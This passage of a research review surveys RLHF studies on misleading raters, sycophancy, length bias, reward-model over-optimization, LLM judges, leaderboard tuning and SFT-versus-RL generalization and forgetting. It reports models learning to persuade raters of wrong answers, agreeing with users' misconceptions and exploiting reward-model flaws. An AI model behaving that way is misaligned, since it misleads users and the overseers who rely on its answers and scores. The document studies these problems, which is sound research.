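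However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined that study's code and reported major faults. During training, the program cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The program also shortened about a third of the programming problems.

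The critics corrected one setting, question answering with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They supplied the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. When they truncated the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since human raters can't read everything either.

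Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular policies still stands. But the study no longer shows that ordinary RLHF leaves correctness unchanged. It is better evidence of what happens when the reward does not distinguish true answers from false ones. A control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this reading. When they rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

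The study also suggests that experience and bonuses are not enough to make raters accurate when time is short. Before any RLHF, these raters misjudged about 4 in 10 arguments. The researchers did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so they could not estimate how much more accurate experts with more time would be.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward a model for telling users what they already believe, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in helpfulness comparisons Anthropic had collected for its assistant. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model that used those features to predict the raters' choices was right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter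 reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

The team then wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers per prompt chose between a reply that corrected the mistake and explained why, and a persuasive reply that agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

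This was a hard test, because the team had used a reward model to pick each false reply from 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers had no internet access. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues could look things up and still missed most factual errors, but the two studies' tasks were too different to show how much access to sources helps.

Some forms of sycophancy increased as Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. They were already present when this stage began, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed too. When the researchers used the reward model to choose the best of several answers, they got fewer sycophantic replies if they put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation it scored.

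But agreeing with the user is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. The grader was a language model whose verdicts matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

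| Dataset | Gap over all claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, raters favored agreement mostly where it was appropriate. Chatbot Arena voters favored it even more strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. Annotators in Community Alignment, who were recruited in five countries to study diverse values, slightly preferred disagreement when the claim was invalid. Sycophantic preferences therefore depend on who the raters are, what they see and what the researchers ask them to judge.

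### Longer answers

Length accounted for about a third of RLHF's advantage over SFT in OpenAI's Reddit study. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length could account for much more. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on three sets of preferences. To separate the effect of length from other factors, they sorted the SFT and PPO answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards within each range.

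| Source of the preferences | Average tokens, SFT and PPO | Reward gain not due to length | PPO's win rate over SFT | Win rate over SFT with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, general questions | 100 and 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes, technical questions | 203 and 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Model-generated preferences, conversations | 59 and 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Only the first row is RLHF in the strict sense. The 2% in that row is uncertain because few SFT and PPO answers were similar in length. The share was 15% in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter.

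For the last column, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers by how close they were to a target length. The resulting models did about as well as those trained with a real reward model. These win rates came from language models simulating human raters, which may themselves favor longer answers.

But length alone can't explain the result. On the general questions, the length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training for length under a KL penalty must also have changed the answers in some other way, perhaps by making them more descriptive. Still, training with the reward model achieved little more than training for length.

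Reward models also exaggerated the raters' preference for longer answers. On the general questions, raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

The fixes had mixed results. Subtracting a length penalty stopped PPO from raising the reward in two of the three settings. For the technical questions, the researchers removed comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and beat those of standard PPO 57% of the time. On the general questions, removing comparisons in the same way left the reward model barely better than chance.

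### Over-optimization of the reward model

Over-optimization can exploit flaws in a reward model, such as a bias toward long answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy trains further against a flawed reward model. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers.

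They then used PPO to train an SFT model against each proxy, and had the gold model score the results. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}]}$$

where $d$ measures the distance from the SFT model, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it fades. The score of the SFT model itself counts as zero. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it looks like this:

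| KL divergence from the SFT model | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | about 0 |

At a divergence of 148, the policy is no better than the SFT model it started from. The proxy's score, which grows roughly in proportion to $d$, would still be rising, so a developer who saw only that score would have no sign that anything was wrong.

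The gold score declined more slowly with larger proxy reward models. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller policy's did.

Here too, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence from the SFT model, although the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. No single divergence is safe for every method. Choosing the best of 1,000 SFT answers optimizes the score heavily at a divergence of only 5.9, while PPO needs far more divergence for a similar effect.

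The formula may also explain why Anthropic and Meta kept collecting new comparisons. If a team covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. In the example, four rounds would raise the score at a distance of 8 from 1.35 to 5.78. This calculation assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

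The gold model was trained on the judgments of OpenAI's labelers, so it shared their errors. If they overlooked a confident falsehood, the gold model could give it a high score. The curve therefore shows where a policy stops pleasing raters, but the policy's accuracy could start to fall earlier. OpenAI's Reddit study had found the same rise and fall with human raters, so replacing them with a model does not explain the curve's shape.

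Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. Moving further from the starting model pays off only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. If data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 22%. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not use PPO.

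DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that GPT-4's preferences for DPO-type models followed Gao and colleagues' formula. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many studies ask a language model to choose the better answer. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), Zheng and colleagues showed that strong models agreed with people on more than 80% of general chat comparisons.

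Raw agreement includes agreement by luck. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.60. The gap widens when chance agreement is higher. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 judges, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points above the corrected figure for every one of them.

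The same study found that judges could give very consistent verdicts and still have a severe position bias, meaning they favored an answer because of where it appeared. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent if the order never changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore checks how often a verdict flips when the order changes. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt avoids position bias. Judges can also favor text from their own model family, or text that resembles it.

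To correct for length, researchers can model the chance of winning as a function of the difference in length:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's answer is, in hundreds of tokens, and $a$ and $b$ are estimated from the judge's past choices. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the corrected win rate. If $a$ is 0.2, $b$ is 0.5 and the model's answer is 100 tokens longer, the raw win rate is 67% and the corrected one is 55%.

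This correction estimates the result if both answers were equally long. It also removes credit for useful length and leaves other biases in place. Singhal and colleagues' length-trained model wrote 18 tokens more than the SFT model on general questions, so a correction of the same strength would remove only about 2 of its 6 points above 50%.

Written rubrics that tell a model judge exactly what to look for can bring its scores much closer to those of experts. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, a security expert and several model judges graded the same attempts with the same rubric, and their scores had a correlation of 0.96. This is a favorable case, with one expert and a technical task.

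Results in law were less encouraging. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, automated judges agreed with human reviewers most on structured criteria and least on presentation. Their ratings of whether the result was correct had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' ratings for solutions written by people, but 0.62 for those written by models. The lower figure is more relevant to comparisons of SFT and RLHF, where models write all the answers.

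*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with three human annotators on human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the annotators, and each judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the annotators' average. Because the annotators barely agreed with one another, their average was a poor standard that no judge could have matched closely. The judges agreed more with one another, but that does not prove they were right.

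A rubric can also add bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values such as supportiveness and empathy because they were likely to make a judge favor agreement, then trained a small Llama model with GRPO on the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, rubrics that emphasized these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that suppressed them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the 2.95-point difference reflects a deliberately unfavorable choice of values.

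### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into a public ranking of language models. Voters write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, whereas OpenAI's labelers had to guess what users wanted. But nobody checks whether the voters notice errors, and developers can tune their models to the ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they did not want to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each measured rating had a standard error of 10 points, random variation in the votes would make the highest rating about 20 points too high.

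Access to data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In the study's experiments, training on even a limited amount of extra Arena data raised scores on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, by up to a relative 112%. Some of that gain may be real improvement on the kinds of questions Arena users ask. The researchers conclude that these practices lead developers to overfit to the Arena instead of improving general quality.

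## Controlled experiments on what each stage contributes

In OpenAI's comparisons of SFT and RLHF models, the training method, the data and the amount of computation all differed. Controlled experiments are meant to change one of these and hold the others fixed. Few use PPO with human feedback. Most use DPO or rewards computed by a program, and their results only partly apply to RLHF.

### SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF from the same base model

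In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared three systems built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The first was an SFT model. The second, best-of-16, generated 16 answers with the SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The third, the RLHF system, was the SFT model trained further using PPO with a KL penalty. Best-of-16 uses human comparisons but no reinforcement learning, so it helps separate the reward model's contribution from PPO's.

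For summarization, the team trained its own models on the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released, then tested them on new Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, it used models from AlpacaFarm, a research project that took its demonstrations from an OpenAI model and its comparisons from people. It tested these models on new prompts like those in training, prompts from other datasets (AlpacaEval), and multi-step instructions, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining each choice. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer.

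RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on every test set, familiar or not. But a model can score higher on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts without generalizing better. For example, a model that falls from 60% on familiar prompts to 50% on unfamiliar ones loses as much as one that falls from 40% to 30%. The researchers therefore also measured this drop, which they call the generalization gap. On news articles and AlpacaEval, the gap was about the same for all three systems. RLHF had a clearly smaller gap than SFT only on the multi-step instructions, the hardest shift. Direct comparisons favored RLHF slightly more, with its win rate against SFT rising by about 3.5% between the familiar prompts and AlpacaEval.

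Best-of-16 beat RLHF at summarization but lost to it at instruction following. The reward model could therefore provide the whole gain in summarization without PPO, but this requires generating 16 summaries for each one delivered. The reward model also transferred well, predicting human choices with 75.8% accuracy on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news.

A small human check casts some doubt on the news result. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, but two human judges preferred each 30% of the time. On 25 Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred each model's summary to the reference 40% of the time, while the human judges preferred the RLHF summary 48% of the time and the SFT summary 40%. These samples are too small to overturn the main result, and Stiennon and colleagues' labelers did rate RLHF above SFT on news.

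The team repeated the summarization work with five OPT models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained the models on one part of the Reddit data, such as short posts, and tested them on the rest. At the largest size, best-of-64 again came first, RLHF second and SFT last. This time the team scored the summaries with another reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons, which may have favored best-of-64 and RLHF because both optimize for such a model.

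### The loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers differ from one another. They used three measures, each of which takes a set of texts and returns a score $D$:

- Distinct n-grams is the share of word sequences, one to five tokens long, that are not repeats, adjusted for text length.
- Sentence-BERT diversity turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between vectors.
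- NLI diversity uses a model that detects logical relations between sentences. The score rises when sentences contradict one another and falls when one implies another.

They applied each measure in two ways. With $O_i$ for a set of 16 answers to prompt $i$, and $N = 500$ prompts, variety per prompt is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i)$$

Variety across prompts is $D$ applied once to a set of 500 answers, one for each prompt. A model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt, but different answers to different prompts, would have very low variety per prompt and normal variety across prompts.

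The largest OPT model came close to that pattern.

| Measure (OPT, 6.7 billion parameters) | Per prompt: SFT | Per prompt: RLHF | Across prompts: SFT | Across prompts: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical copies of one summary would have a distinct n-gram score of roughly 0.06, so this RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary every time. In the LLaMA experiments, variety per prompt also fell sharply on the first two measures, though NLI diversity hardly changed. Variety across prompts fell slightly, which the researchers take as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. The largest OPT model showed no such drop, so this part of the finding is weak.

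Raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ made the summaries worse and reduced variety per prompt further. The formula for the best policy implies that a larger $\beta$ should increase variety by bringing the policy closer to the varied SFT model, so these PPO runs probably did not reach the best policy.

These results all come from summarization. In early tests on instruction following, the team saw no meaningful difference in variety. It suspects this is because the measures are suited to short texts, and notes that RLHF models write longer answers, which distorts the scores.

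### Dividing a fixed budget between demonstrations and comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues conceded that a fair test of RLHF would spend as much labeler time on demonstrations as on comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran a version of that test with DPO in *Balancing the Budget*. They set budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples and made demonstrations 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each, with preference pairs making up the rest. They always ran SFT before DPO.

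The study used more than 1,000 training runs on Llama and Qwen models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It covered four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, following precise instructions and solving grade-school math problems. The team trained and tested models on each task separately.

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, models did better when a larger share went to preference data, often three preference pairs for every demonstration. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, models trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them for SFT, did as well as models trained on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them for SFT.

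| | 5,000 examples, 25% SFT | 20,000 examples, 75% SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,250 | 15,000 |
| Preference pairs | 3,750 | 5,000 |
| Cost if a model writes the data | $7 | $40 |
| Cost if people write the data | $3,100 to $3,800 | $10,900 to $18,400 |

The larger dataset has 12 times as many demonstrations and a third more pairs, but the extra data didn't improve the scores. The costs for model-written data come from the team's own spending on mathematics data, $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per pair. The costs for human-written data are estimates cited in the paper, $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. When the researchers varied the relative prices, spending heavily on demonstrations was best only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

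However, applying DPO directly to the base model, without any SFT, improved small models little or not at all. Larger models eventually got better at summarization and following instructions, but improved only modestly in mathematics. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on SFT before DPO improved results by 15 to 20% over DPO alone on tests such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

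To see why, the researchers read 50 answers to GSM8K problems. The base model often replied with a word or a phrase, even when the prompt told it to work step by step. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it showed some working but did not follow the required format. Using 1,000 of the 10,000 examples for SFT fixed the format. The researchers' explanation is that DPO penalizes movement away from the reference model, here the base model, which gives worked solutions a very low probability. Weakening the penalty helped a little, which fits this explanation. The rarity of good answers in the model's own output can be an obstacle for PPO, but it can't explain this result because DPO doesn't sample from the policy.

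In mathematics, the best split of the budget between SFT and preference data was only modestly better than SFT alone. The case for preference data is therefore stronger for tasks such as summarization, where OpenAI's human labelers provided the pairs, although GPT-4o judged the results. Swamy and colleagues found that fitting a reward model gets more out of the same comparisons than training on them directly. If that holds generally, the best split for RLHF would give a larger share to comparisons.

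### Whether SFT memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts both text and images learns a rule or only the answers that went with one wording of it. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new values given in the prompt. In a street navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

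After a first round of SFT, training split into two branches with equal computation. One continued with SFT, and the other switched to PPO with rewards from a program. The table shows the percentage of card games solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the new rule.

| Task | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
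| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Changes in appearance had similar effects. When the model was trained on playing cards with black suits and tested on red ones, more SFT lowered its score from 23.6% to 13.7%, while using PPO instead raised it from 23.6% to 41.2%.

The damage from extra SFT is more striking than the benefit of PPO. After PPO, the model still failed about 85% of card games under the new rule. PPO's benefit also depended on a generous setup, in which a program identified errors in the model's answer and let it try again. In the text card game under the new rule, PPO improved performance by 5.99 percentage points with ten such checks, but by only 0.48 with one.

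The reinforcement learning also relied on SFT more than the title suggests. When the team applied PPO directly to the base model, every run failed because the model rambled and the scoring program could not find an answer. PPO also could not repair a model that had gone through far too much SFT. The experiment therefore supports SFT followed by reinforcement learning over SFT alone, but it does not support dropping SFT. Kirk and colleagues describe a similar earlier result by Ramamurthy and colleagues, who used mostly hand-coded rewards and models of 220 million parameters. In that work, reinforcement learning generally beat SFT, and the two together did best.

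Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse under new rules and looked for its cause. Besides the card game, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When the prompt replaced the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" with numbers, models trained by SFT on bare answers solved none of the puzzles. The researchers then kept the prompt that asked for numbers but made the program accept only the old words. In this test, the Qwen model solved 93% of the puzzles and the Llama model 90%. The models could still solve Sokoban, but they had learned to ignore the instructions, which had never changed during training.

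The team tried two remedies. It varied the prompts, for example by giving the four moves random new names in each training example, and it added worked reasoning to the demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of problems the Qwen model solved.

| Training | Sokoban: as trained | Sokoban: numbered moves | Sokoban: hardest puzzles | Cards: as trained | Cards: face cards 11 to 13 | Cards: five cards |
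|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 89 | 29 |
| Short SFT, then GRPO | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but did not improve results on harder puzzles. They also barely helped on Chu and colleagues' own card test, where the new rule introduces numbers above 10 that never occurred in training. The improvement on that test came from worked reasoning. With both varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test in the table. Results for the Llama model were similar, except that reinforcement learning scored higher on five cards, by 37% to 23%.

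This comparison favors SFT in two ways. The worked reasoning came from another Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The team kept only its correct answers, so SFT was passing on what reinforcement learning had found. Some of the reinforcement learning runs also performed poorly. The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had trained on, against 99% for the best SFT version. Lin and colleagues show that the SFT loss itself doesn't prevent generalization on these tasks, but not that one could have produced such good demonstrations without reinforcement learning.

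Most later work has also looked for an explanation in the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to close the generalization gap in models that handle images and text. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalize better than reinforcement learning if the dataset is carefully mixed and both methods are allowed to sample the same number of answers. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticizes many earlier comparisons for using small or old base models, or demonstrations of uneven quality. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly suggests that poor generalization may come from unfavorable training conditions.

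Reinforcement learning still outperforms SFT in many practical comparisons. It did so consistently in the legal translation experiments of *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026). That paper also cites a medical study in which reinforcement learning scored 8 percentage points higher on unfamiliar questions. A developer with ordinary demonstrations may well see the gap that Chu and colleagues described, even if better demonstrations would remove it.

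Little of this dispute involves human feedback. The central experiments used narrow tasks with one fixed prompt format, and a program checked the answers to determine the reward. The SFT data for a general assistant contains thousands of differently worded requests, so a model has less opportunity to learn to ignore its instructions. Kirk and colleagues ran the closest test that used human feedback. On two of their three unfamiliar test sets, the SFT models' performance dropped no more than the RLHF models' did.

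### Forgetting earlier skills

Training a model on a new skill can damage the skills it already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one skill at a time. They recorded the gain on that skill and the average drop on other tests, including mathematics and safety. The SFT demonstrations were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with program-checked rewards. The table gives results in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

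| Model and new skill | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
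| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT improved instruction following more than GRPO did, but every SFT run damaged other skills. A lower learning rate reduced both the damage and the gain.

Removing the KL penalty made little difference to GRPO's advantage, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. The most important factor was on-policy training, in which the model trains on its own current answers. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data, SFT reached about the same accuracy as before with little or no forgetting.

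Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar result with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a robot-control model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. GRPO again caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, this time with no KL penalty.

Their explanation is that a task often has many correct solutions, and on-policy training finds one close to the original model. In one experiment, a small network classified handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting a digit, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. As an invented example, suppose that for an image of a 4 the network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.2 and odd digits the remaining 0.2. Rewarding every even answer can remove the odd ones, leaving 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". The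 KL divergence of this policy from the original is $\log(1/0.8) = 0.22$. If the SFT labels are all "8", fitting them exactly gives a divergence of $\log(1/0.2) = 1.61$, even though both policies are always correct. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a simplified class of policies, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the basic policy gradient method converges to the correct policy nearest the original.

In the digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the team used. For the language models it explained 71%. The researchers then calculated the labels that would keep the network as close as possible to its starting point, and a network trained on them with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their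 experiments, but both teams identify on-policy data as the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

A simulation by Chen and colleagues supports Lambert's point that the usual intuition about forward KL, that it makes SFT forget less than reinforcement learning, fails for policies with multiple peaks. When the policy had a single peak, SFT lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge and reinforcement learning lost 0.70. When the policy had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, SFT lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning left the old peak largely intact.

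On-policy data can help even when all the training is supervised. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on a series of tasks, mixing in answers the models had written for earlier tasks. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average performance loss on earlier tasks fell from 13.93 points to 2.29 when the replayed answers amounted to 1% of the earlier data, and to 0.65 at 10%.

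Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers. Models trained with SimPO lost roughly as much of their earlier skill as models trained with SFT. An on-policy method that used only correct answers preserved those skills as well as GRPO did, which suggests that on-policy training protected them, rather than exposure to bad answers. If so, RLHF with PPO should preserve old skills better than DPO on a fixed dataset, but neither team tested this with human comparisons.

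RLHF also doesn't meet one condition of the theory, that many answers score equally well. A program that checks answers marks many of them as equally correct, so the policy can settle on those nearest to its starting behavior. A reward model gives almost every answer a different score, so training keeps pushing the policy toward higher-scoring answers, and the KL penalty may matter more. Forgetting does occur in RLHF. The InstructGPT team mixed pretraining text into PPO because RLHF had lowered its models' scores on standard language tests. Both 2025 studies also started from language models that had already been through post-training, so they measured forgetting when a skill is added to a finished assistant, which may differ from forgetting during the first SFT stage on a base model.

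## Experiments on the order and mixing of the stages

In the standard recipe, supervised fine-tuning ends before reinforcement learning begins. Several teams have tested whether overlapping the two stages produces better models. The earliest experiment, in the InstructGPT project, used human feedback. Most later ones use rewards from a program that checks the model's answers, usually in mathematics.

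### The pretraining mix in InstructGPT

PPO made GPT-3 better at following instructions but worse on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", and they worried that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable models that had not been aligned. To reduce it, they added ordinary pretraining text to the PPO stage. The full objective was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[ \log \pi_\theta(z) \big]$$

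The first part is the usual RLHF objective. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the model for assigning high probability to pretraining text $z$. The table shows results for the models with 175 billion parameters when the prompt included worked examples. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
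| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing pretraining text into PPO training recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, but it helped less when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, PPO scored 13.1, and PPO with pretraining text scored 15.2. The SFT model scored only 15.8, so reinforcement learning did not cause all of the loss.

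A stronger KL penalty would have been a simpler remedy, but it did not solve the problem. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team raised $\beta$ to 2, 100 times its usual value, and used GPT-3 as the reference. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts, while pretraining text covers a much wider range of language. The result is in tension with Shenfeld and colleagues' later finding that divergence on the new task predicts most of the forgetting.

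For the same small model, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more reversed the losses, and the team settled on 27.8 for all sizes. This lowered the reward-model score somewhat, but labelers' ratings hardly depended on the exact value. The larger drawback was that training took twice as long, because the team used eight pretraining examples for every PPO episode. With only four, the loss on pretraining text often kept rising. The benefit also faded in longer runs. When the team doubled the number of episodes for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

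### Adding an SFT loss to preference tuning

A second stage may erase some of what the first stage taught. On QuAC, SFT raised the score from 45.4 to 48.8, but the model trained with plain PPO scored 36.0. The comparison is imperfect because the PPO models started from a different SFT run.

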